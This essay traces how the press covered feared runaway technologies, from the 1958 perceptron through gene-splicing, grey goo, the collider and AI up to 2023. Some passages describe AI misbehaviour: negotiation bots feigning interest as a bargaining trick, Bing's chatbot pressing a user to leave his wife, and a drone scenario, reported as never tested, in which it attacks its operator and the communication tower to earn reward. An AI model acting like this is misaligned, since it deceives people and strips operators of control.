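Some stories about thinking machines made forecasts specific enough to compare with the machine the reporter saw. One of the best known was about the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed with US Navy funding. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* dates the perceptron's first public demonstration, in Washington, to 7 July 1958.

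A perceptron is a network of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In its simplest form, an output unit receives signals $x_1, x_2, \dots$, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It gives one answer if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots > \theta$$

and the other answer if not, where $\theta$ is a threshold. The network learns by changing its weights until it gives the right answers more often. At the demonstration there was no purpose-built machine yet, only a simulation on an IBM 704 computer belonging to the Weather Bureau. The computer received cards with squares marked on the left or the right, and after about fifty trials it could tell one kind from the other.

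*The New York Times* printed a wire agency's report the next day. According to its first sentence, the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Further down, Rosenblatt said only that it would be possible *in principle* to build brains that reproduced on an assembly line and were conscious. The opening had turned this possibility into something the Navy expected. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt's remark without the words "in principle", so it also overstates his claim. The reporter also wrote that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech, but introduced this with "it was predicted", so readers could not tell who had predicted it.

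Other newspapers went further: punctum books' *Perceptron* mentions the headline "Shades of Frankenstein!". Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the popular press had handled the announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He thought the coverage had helped turn other scientists against his work, though he also blamed the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports. He considered the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model", and building artificial intelligence was not his main purpose.

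A punctum books publication blames the press, the financial backers and the inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, for overselling the perceptron. The newspaper report supports that. At the demonstration, Rosenblatt told reporters that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that perceptrons might explore other planets.

The only dated forecast was that a perceptron able to read and write would be ready in about a year, for $100,000. The Mark I, the machine Rosenblatt's team built, had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. In 1964 Burck reported that it had for years been getting better at recognising letters and numbers. This was a very limited kind of reading, and the machine didn't write. The undated forecasts eventually did better. Much larger networks descended from the perceptron now recognise faces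 and translate speech, about half a century later than a reader in 1958 might have expected.

### Shakey, 1970

In 1969 Marvin Minsky, the perceptron's best-known critic, and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple perceptrons could not learn certain distinctions that look easy. A year later *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky a forecast bolder than anything in the perceptron stories.

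The occasion was Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. It was a box on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, linked by radio to a large computer. Told to push a block off a platform, it could work out that it first had to fetch a ramp, push the ramp against the platform and roll up it. This was an important advance because the robot planned the steps itself. But it worked only in a few bare rooms, among large, plain blocks, and it often stood still for minutes while the computer calculated.

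In *Life* of 20 November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach introduced the robot "Shaky" as "the first electronic person", a phrase he attributed to a young scientist at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that, with the right equipment, such a robot could roam the Moon for months without direction from Earth. More than thirty years later, NASA still sent its Mars rovers daily instructions.

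Darrach then quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Within months it would reach genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Once computers had control, people might never get it back, and with luck the computers would keep them as pets. Many readers had recently seen the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) lists among the decade's stories of technology out of control.

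Minsky insisted that Darrach had misquoted him. Two of his other forecasts give his denial some support, because their dates are much later than *Life*'s. In 1964 Burck reported his prediction that computers would "in many ways" be smarter than men in thirty years. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes him as expecting in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem "within a generation". However, the same article quotes him as adding that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", which is close to both the joke and the timetable he denied. If that quotation is accurate, Darrach may have invented less than Minsky remembered.

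Darrach asked other researchers about the forecast. Many thought it too hopeful and suggested fifteen years, but by his account they all agreed that the machine was coming. These researchers were enthusiasts too, and their estimate of fifteen years was also far too short. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

In 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate in which the mathematician James Lighthill, who had just written a damning report on AI for the British government, called the general-purpose robot a mirage. Three researchers disagreed with him, including John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Viewers could see that experts were divided over whether such a robot was possible, while *Life*'s readers had learned only that they disagreed about when thinking machines would arrive.

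### Deep Blue, 1997

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match in New York, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. Deep Blue could only play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second, scored each one by rules that its programmers and several grandmasters had worked out, and chose the move that led to the best outcome against strong replies.

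Before the match, *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". Afterwards, the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote an essay for *The Weekly Standard* headlined "Be Afraid". This time IBM, the maker, did not start the exaggeration. It wanted attention and promoted related computers for finance and drug research, but its website answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence.

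Kasparov did more than IBM to portray the computer as having a mind. In 1996, after a match against an earlier version, he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. During the 1997 match, he thought some of the computer's moves were so human that he hinted at cheating, which IBM denied. A member of the IBM team later attributed one baffling move in the first game of that match to a programming bug.

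The result came thirty years later than the computer scientist Herbert Simon had forecast. In 1957 he predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and he stood by that prediction when Burck interviewed him in 1964. Wiener's friends were more accurate in expecting machines to play master chess in 10 to 25 years. In 1983 a computer called Belle became the first to earn the title of master in the United States.

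Other coverage underestimated how quickly computers would improve. In July 1997 *The New York Times* described the board game Go as a much harder test than chess, and quoted an astrophysicist who thought it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at it. In 2016 a computer beat one of the world's best players.

### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

Reporters have used the runaway frame for biology and physics as well as nuclear power. In 1973 American scientists worked out how to cut genes from one organism and copy them inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people.

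About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. The organisers admitted sixteen journalists, who agreed to hold their stories until the meeting ended, so they heard the whole argument before writing about it. The scientists decided to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

The coverage became more heated when Harvard planned a new laboratory. At hearings in the summer of 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of incurable diseases and even a monster. *The New York Times Magazine* published a biochemist's article called "New Strains of Life—or Death". The city paused the riskier experiments and asked a panel of ordinary residents, including a nurse and a former mayor, to review the issue. After months of testimony, the panel recommended allowing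 the research with some extra precautions, and the city agreed in February 1977. Vellucci still had doubts, and that May he asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate newspaper reports of a "strange, orange-eyed creature" in a nearby town.

Researchers meanwhile tested the fear directly. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium could not easily become one that causes epidemics. Government scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The government began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. The precautions may explain why there was no epidemic before then, but none followed after the rules were loosened, which suggests that the original fears were exaggerated. By October 1980 the biggest story about gene-splicing was financial, as shares in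 Genentech more than doubled within an hour of going on sale.

### Grey goo, 2000 to 2004

Butler had written that machines would depend on people until they could reproduce. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that this dependence, which protected people, was about to end. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", dealt with genetic engineering, robots and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules). He wrote that a machine that copies itself can get out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed giving up research that was too dangerous.

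Joy's most memorable example was "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic machines that turn everything into copies of themselves. It came from a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. If one machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same, the number after $t$ seconds is

$$N = 2^{t/1000}$$

After ten hours there would be $2^{36}$ machines, or about 69 billion. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth within two days, but added that they would run out of chemicals long before that. The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful that anybody can build the first machine, or that it would find enough energy and material outside a laboratory.

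The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley attacked the first assumption in *Scientific American* in 2001, arguing that mechanical fingers would be too fat and sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that his designs didn't need such fingers. The fear reached the front pages in Britain in April 2003, when *The Mail on Sunday* reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The prince later wrote that he had never used the expression and regarded self-replicating robots as science fiction.

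The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In July 2004 they reported seeing no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. They were more concerned about the tiny loose particles that industry was already making and that people might inhale. A few weeks earlier, Drexler had agreed that molecular manufacturing did not require self-replicating machines. After that the goo mostly disappeared from serious coverage, and reporters turned to the particles. In 2008, for instance, they covered a finding that some long carbon nanotubes harmed mice much as asbestos does.

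### The collider, 2008

In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the start-up of the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that smashes protons together at very high energies. They feared that it might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, planned to switch it on that September.

On 1 September 2008 *The Sun* told British readers that the world would end in nine days. Indian television channels broadcast alarming programmes, and one father told reporters that his teenage daughter had killed herself after watching them. Even if collisions in the Large Hadron Collider could have ended the world, the date was wrong. On 10 September the operators only sent protons around the ring one beam at a time, so none collided.

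CERN had already asked physicists to examine the danger, and they published their report in June. Their main argument was that cosmic rays strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider can produce. They estimated that these collisions had already amounted to about a hundred thousand of the collider's entire research programmes, without destroying the planet.

Critics reasonably replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a head-on collision might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would not have survived for as long as astronomers know they have.

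A subtler objection came from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An argument that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion may itself contain a mistake. If $A$ means that the argument is sound, the real probability of disaster $X$ is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

If one such argument in a thousand is flawed, the second term may be far larger than the first. This is a reason to want several independent arguments, which the physicists had. It does not show that the danger was large, because the collider may be safe even if a safety argument is flawed.

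On 19 September an electrical fault caused a helium leak that put the collider out of action for more than a year and gave reporters a real accident to cover. The Hawaiian court dismissed the lawsuit a week later. When an appeal court upheld the decision in August 2010, the collider had been smashing protons together for months. The judges found that "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth" had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' complaint that the US government had failed to write an environmental impact statement.

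## Coverage of AI from 2012 to mid-2022

In February 2009, a group of computer scientists met at Asilomar, where biologists had debated gene-splicing in 1975. They discussed whether their own field needed limits. That summer, *The New York Times* reported that the scientists feared losing control of computer systems that did everything "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone".

AI received little news coverage in 2012, but advances in neural networks brought it more. Researchers had found that networks with many layers, distant descendants of the perceptron, improved greatly when trained on large amounts of data, a method they called deep learning. In June 2012 *The New York Times* described a Google network of 16,000 processors that had learned to recognize cats from ten million unlabeled YouTube images. By November the paper had run a front-page story on deep learning.

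### The 47 percent estimate

In September 2013 the Oxford economist Carl Frey and engineer Michael Osborne released *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. This became the best-known figure in a decade of stories about robots and work. *Behind the headline number*, by the economists Coelli and Borland (2019), examined how Frey and Osborne had arrived at the figure and reported that other publications had cited *The Future of Employment* more than 4,100 times by August 2019.

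Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in each occupation if it had enough data, and they answered yes for 37 of the 70. They then took nine ratings from a US government database, for qualities such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, which they thought machines would find hard to match. A statistical program learned which ratings went with a "yes" and used them to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Finally, they added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability of at least 0.7:

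$$\text{share at high risk} = \frac{\sum_{p_i \ge 0.7} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for occupation $i$ and $E_i$ is the number of people who worked in it in 2010. The 47 percent includes all the workers in an occupation at 0.71 but none in an occupation at 0.69. When Coelli and Borland moved the cut-off to 0.5, the share rose to 64 percent, and at 0.9 it fell to 31 percent.

The estimate was about what machines might be able to do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that would also depend on wages, laws and public acceptance. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

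Headlines repeated the number without most of these conditions. In March 2014 Bloomberg ran the headline "Your Job Taught to Machines Puts Half U.S. Work at Risk", which sounds like a process already under way. In 2015 the BBC published an online calculator, "Will a robot take your job?", that let readers look up the risk for their own occupation. The biographical article *Carl Benedikt Frey* also mentions a 2019 segment on HBO's comedy programme *Last Week Tonight*. Even Coelli and Borland, who were trying to correct the record, summarised the finding as a risk "in the next 10 to 20 years", without the "perhaps".

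Frey and Osborne also contributed to this by writing in the same paper that occupations with a high probability of automation "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which a reporter could fairly read as a forecast. Frey later said that the study did not mean the end of work, and *The Economist* called him "an accidental doom-monger".

A lower estimate got less attention. Economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, because two people with the same job title may do different tasks. They estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. LSE's *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* called the OECD study "predictably underreported". The lower estimate may not be more accurate, though. Coelli and Borland point out that the underlying survey sorted workers into only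 39 broad occupational groups, which hides differences between jobs, and they think this explains most of the gap between the estimates.

Coelli and Borland also doubted some of the original 70 answers. Frey and Osborne had classified accountants as fully automatable, although accountants interview staff and interpret what they find. AI models have since become much better at such tasks, but Frey and Osborne's question was about the equipment available in 2013.

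Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7 percent in the occupations Frey and Osborne had classed as high-risk, and by about 11 percent in the others. The number of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, rose from 1.14 million to more than two million. Five years is too short to test a forecast for a decade or two, and Frey and Osborne had not forecast employment. But the figures count against reading the headlines to mean that half of all jobs were about to disappear. Coelli and Borland found that the older distinction between routine and non-routine jobs predicted the changes better. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1 percent.

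### Hawking, AlphaGo and Facebook's chatbots

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and the interview was mainly about its new software, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. When the BBC's technology correspondent asked about AI, Hawking said that the primitive forms people already had were very useful. He was afraid of a later kind that could match or surpass people, because it might redesign itself faster and faster while humans evolved slowly. AI researchers call this repeated redesign recursive self-improvement.

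The BBC's online headline was about the end of mankind. Further down, the article quoted the inventor of a chatbot called Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". Hawking gave no date, so the two men may not have disagreed about the next few decades. Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" that October, and for years afterwards reporters cited him and Hawking together as the famous people who were worried about AI.

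AlphaGo provided much better evidence of fast progress. In March 2016 the program, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. Two years earlier, a programmer who had written one of the strongest Go programs had guessed that beating the top players might take another ten years. AlphaGo's neural networks learned to judge positions from millions of examples in human games, and then from playing against themselves, whereas Deep Blue had relied on its programmers' rules. Commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent.

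Reporters were right to treat the match as a milestone, although AlphaGo could only play Go. The coverage had a political effect in South Korea, where two days after the last game the government promised about a trillion won (some $860 million) for AI research.

The 2017 reports about Facebook's chatbots were false. That June, Facebook researchers published a paper on programs that bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. The programs earned points for a good deal but none for writing proper English, and after practising against each other they produced strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language recognisable.

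At the end of July, news outlets began to present this as a narrow escape. *The Sun* reported that Facebook had shut off an experiment after two robots began speaking in a language only they could understand. The technology site BGR said engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Reporters had presented a flaw in the training as a secret language and a change of settings as an emergency. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", and the BBC, Gizmodo and the fact-checking site Snopes soon published corrections.

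Most of the July stories left out a result in the paper that had some bearing on control. A few of the programs had learned to pretend to be interested in an item they didn't want, so that they could later give it up as a concession.

### How often reporters mentioned a loss of control

These stories are easy to remember, which makes them a poor guide to how common such coverage was. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured AI coverage in the *New York Times*. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft computer scientist who had co-chaired the Asilomar study, collected more than three million articles from 1986 to the spring of 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI and tick which hopes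 and concerns on a list it expressed.

AI's share of the newspaper's articles was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and worries about jobs also increased sharply. The fear that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, during a slump in the industry.

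The tripling started from a very low base, as Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of a loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. They labeled a paragraph as mentioning a concern if even one worker marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two workers to mark the paragraph would have eliminated the false labels but missed about 40 percent of the real cases. The upward trend is probably real, since a similar one appeared in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, but its exact size is uncertain.

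*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) covers 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and two technology publications, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. A program sorted the articles into 14 groups by their vocabulary, and the researchers named each group after its most typical words. The number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018.

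The tone became more critical as AI moved out of the laboratory. Articles on regulation and governance rose from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks. Biased data came up most often (931 articles), followed by surveillance (756), cybercrime and cyberwar (621) and misinformation (279). Only 93 articles, or 3 percent, fell into the group about labour automation, although articles in other groups may have mentioned jobs in passing.

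Nguyen and Hekman did not include loss of control among their four risks, so their study doesn't show whether that fear was also growing. The criticism they measured was mostly about companies, governments and criminals using AI to harm people. Such harm can occur even when a system does exactly what its owners want, which makes it very different from the danger Hawking warned about.

The most detailed count comes from Vicsek and colleagues, who recorded each kind of harm separately in their 208 articles from three American dailies. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, the last year before ChatGPT. The most common complaint was that AI didn't work very well, which 53 percent of the articles mentioned in some form. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, and a fifth raised privacy. Nine percent fell into a category for unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", the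 study's closest match to the runaway frame. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, less than a decade after the 47 percent estimate, and only a few mentioned human extinction.

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In one of the period's more dramatic pieces, a columnist at the paper then wrote that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Two days later the *Post* printed a reply by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team before the company dismissed them. They urged reporters to stop "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems".

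### Company sources and the tone of stories

Most AI stories in these years began with something a company had made or announced. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's later *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

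Academics did not always provide an independent check. Reuters Institute's *Academic Sourcing in News Coverage of AI* (2019) looked at how often the news mentioned the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and in the United States. In each country, ten people accounted for more than 70 percent of the mentions. They were not always the most cited by other scientists, and many had strong ties to companies. The reporting was also concentrated. Nguyen and Hekman found that one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote close to 200 of the articles in *Wired* and *The New York Times*.

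Brennen and his colleagues also argued that British coverage led people to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". Each article described a separate product, such as one for reading scans or spotting fraud, but together they suggested that something called AI could solve nearly any problem. A fact-checker would miss this kind of exaggeration because every article might be accurate.

Vicsek and colleagues measured how the choice of sources correlated with tone. They classed a source as invested if the person had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Both a company's chief executive and a university scientist describing her own program counted as invested.

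| People quoted | Articles | Benefits led | Costs led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people, or nobody at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 71 and 12 percent, even with such small groups, but the sources may not have caused it. Reporters naturally call the company when they cover a product launch and a lawyer when they cover a wrongful arrest, so the subject may determine both the sources and the tone. Researchers would need to compare articles on the same event to isolate the effect of sources.

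Coverage also depended on the newspaper. When *The New York Times* quoted only invested people, its reporters still stressed the costs in 38 percent of the articles, often by adding criticism in their own voice. At *The Wall Street Journal* the figure was 7 percent. Politicians and former employees of technology companies tended to appear in critical stories. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those emphasised costs.

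Across the whole sample, 46 percent of the articles emphasised benefits and 37 percent emphasised costs. Benefits came out ahead only because of the *Journal*, which supplied nearly half the articles and emphasised benefits in 58 percent of them. In the other two papers combined, 46 percent of the articles emphasised costs and only 34 percent emphasised benefits.

### Routine stories and memorable ones

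The heavy use of company sources helps explain why coverage of doom was so rare. A company launching a translation program or a warehouse robot wants to talk about what the product does now, and its critics mostly respond to that. Nine out of ten of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read were mainly about the present. Extinction and mass unemployment were concerns about the future, so reporters mostly wrote about them when something prompted them to, such as an interview with a famous physicist or a striking estimate from Oxford.

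The growth in critical stories about AI is compatible with the scarcity of frightening ones. As more people used AI products, reporters found more faults in them, and they could write about a biased hiring program without asking whether machines would one day take over.

Routine coverage was mostly sober about existing AI products, but it gave readers little idea of how quickly AI was about to improve. Articles about AI disappointing people were more common than articles making grand promises. On 29 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Tech Giants Pour Billions Into AI, but Hype Doesn't Always Match Reality", which was accurate about much of what companies were then selling. The three newspapers rarely used the words "superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work) or "artificial general intelligence",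 and when they did, they usually criticised the terms. Of the 41 percent of articles that compared the present with the future, most predicted that AI would improve in some way, but few described a sudden change.

All four studies used English-language publications from the United States or Britain, and three included *The New York Times*, so their results are less independent than they look. None measured American television news, and article counts don't measure how many people saw each article. Vicsek and colleagues warn that the newspapers they studied may have been more critical than other media. Tabloids could differ in other ways, and probably published more stories about runaway machines. For example, Nguyen and Hekman's sample includes *Gizmodo*'s correction of the Facebook story but not *The Sun*'s original.

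## ChatGPT and the warnings of extinction, late 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Until then, reporters had rarely written about AI causing human extinction. Between February and June 2023, fears that AI might escape control or end humanity appeared on the front page of *The New York Times* and the cover of *Time*.

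### "I want to be alive"

In February 2023 Microsoft let a small group of testers try a chatbot built into its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology. *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) described Kevin Roose's two-hour exchange with the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. *The New York Times*, where Roose was a technology columnist, put the column on its front page and published the transcript online with the headline "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive.'" and a purple devil emoji.

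The transcript shows what led to those words. Roose had explained the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and asked the chatbot about its own. It replied that it didn't know whether it had one, but maybe it did. He then asked it to imagine what such a self would be like and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot agreed, added "Please remember that this is not the real me", and began its list of wishes with "If I have a shadow self". The headline left out the "if", much as the first sentence of the 1958 perceptron story had left out "in principle". McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the chatbot to an improvising actor who goes along with whatever a partner suggests.

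The chatbot's wishes are easier to explain as improvisation than its declarations of love, because it kept returning to love even though Roose repeatedly tried to change the subject. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he didn't know why. Other testers had strange conversations too. In an NPR report, WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, the technology reporter Matt O'Brien recalled that the chatbot had compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

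Roose's column was more careful than its headline. He wrote that he had pushed the chatbot on purpose, that it was not sentient and that it could talk about hacking computers but not do it. He feared that such systems would learn to influence people. His column is good evidence that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour its own executives couldn't explain, but not that the product wanted to escape. Microsoft could also still restrict it. Mollman (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public, and that on 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

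### Two open letters, a resignation and a magazine cover

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* made the news at the end of March 2023. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000 and included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter listed propaganda, job losses and "loss of control of our civilization" together, without separate evidence for each, and did not use the word "extinction".

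Reuters at first described the request accurately. The web address of its story, which appears in the mailing-list post *Open letter urging to pause AI*, names Musk first but limits the pause to training systems that can outperform GPT-4. Reuters later used the shorter headline "Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'". A reader could take that to mean a pause on all AI development, although the signatories had written that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". The institute repeated the point on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*.

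The day before, people at a televised White House briefing had laughed when a Fox News correspondent asked about an essay in *Time* by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too little and expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if somebody built a superhuman AI under present conditions.

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because his work on neural networks had helped to create deep learning. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported his resignation with the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". The headline was fair. Hinton said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His most immediate worry, however, was that false pictures, videos and text would leave people unable to tell what was true. He also objected to any suggestion that he had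 left to criticise Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company.

*Why Worry?*, published in the small magazine Asterisk, describes a rapid change in opinion. In January, the

magazine's editors had expected to struggle to persuade outsiders to take AI risk seriously. A few months later, they wrote, there had been a "vibe shift", and "our moms are scared".

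On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ended by naming pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was short because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

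The BBC used the headline "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". This changed the meaning of the statement only slightly, because the signatories' demand that mitigating the risk be a priority implied that the risk existed. Reporters had greater difficulty with the lack of any probability, date or mechanism, which left them no argument to check. Many stories therefore relied on the signatories' reputations. Critics replied that such warnings distracted from present harms or served the companies' interests.

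*Time* then put the words "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its 12 June issue, with the letters "a" and "i" glowing in "Humanity", followed by the question "How Real Is the Risk?" Some of the reaction left out the question, including TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News*, whose headline described the cover as a declaration.

Inside the issue, *Survival of the Fittest* (Hendrycks, 2023) described a slower process than the cover suggested. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, imagined a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then gives it control of the inbox, and keeps "promoting" it as it outperforms the staff. Samuel Butler had predicted a similarly gradual surrender to machines in 1863. Hendrycks also wrote that experts were still debating the exact nature of the risks.

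Apart from the Bing conversation, these stories were about people's fears rather than anything an AI system had done. The same week as the extinction statement, reporters seemed to have found an actual incident.

### The drone that killed nobody

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), a long, wide-ranging report written for the society, included a short passage on a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), the society headed this passage "Is Skynet here already?", after the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

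The passage, which the software developer Willison (2023) copied on 1 June, describes a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone was sent to destroy missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each attack. Because the drone's training had rewarded it for destroying sites, it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. "We trained the system" not to kill the operator, Hamilton said in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, so it instead began destroying the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders.

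The reasoning is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the drone finds $n$ missile sites and earns $R$ points for each one it destroys, while the operator forbids a share $v$ of the attacks. An obedient drone earns $n(1-v)R$. A drone that first gets rid of the operator can attack every site and earns $nR$, minus any penalty $c$ for doing so. Disobedience pays if

$$nR - c > n(1-v)R, \quad \text{or} \quad nvR > c$$

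If the drone earns 10 points for each of 20 sites and the operator forbids a quarter of the attacks, the drone gains 50 points by killing the operator when there is no penalty. A 100-point penalty turns that gain into a loss of 50 points, but destroying the tower still carries no penalty. Norbert Wiener had warned of the same kind of mistake in 1960, when he wrote about computers that win war games on points.

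The story makes sense, however, only if the drone may fire when it receives no reply. If it needs approval before each attack, killing the operator or cutting the link would stop it from earning any points. The society had written that a person gave the final go-ahead, so a reporter could have asked why the drone was able to attack without a reply. A more basic question for the Air Force was whether the test had taken place.

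Many outlets published the story before learning that the test had never happened. The web address of a copy on the site DP Tribune still contains the words "us military ai drone simulation kills operator before being told it is bad". PC Gamer's address includes "going rogue and killing its simulated human operator". Nobody would have died even if the test had been real, but a person skimming headlines could easily have missed the word "simulation".

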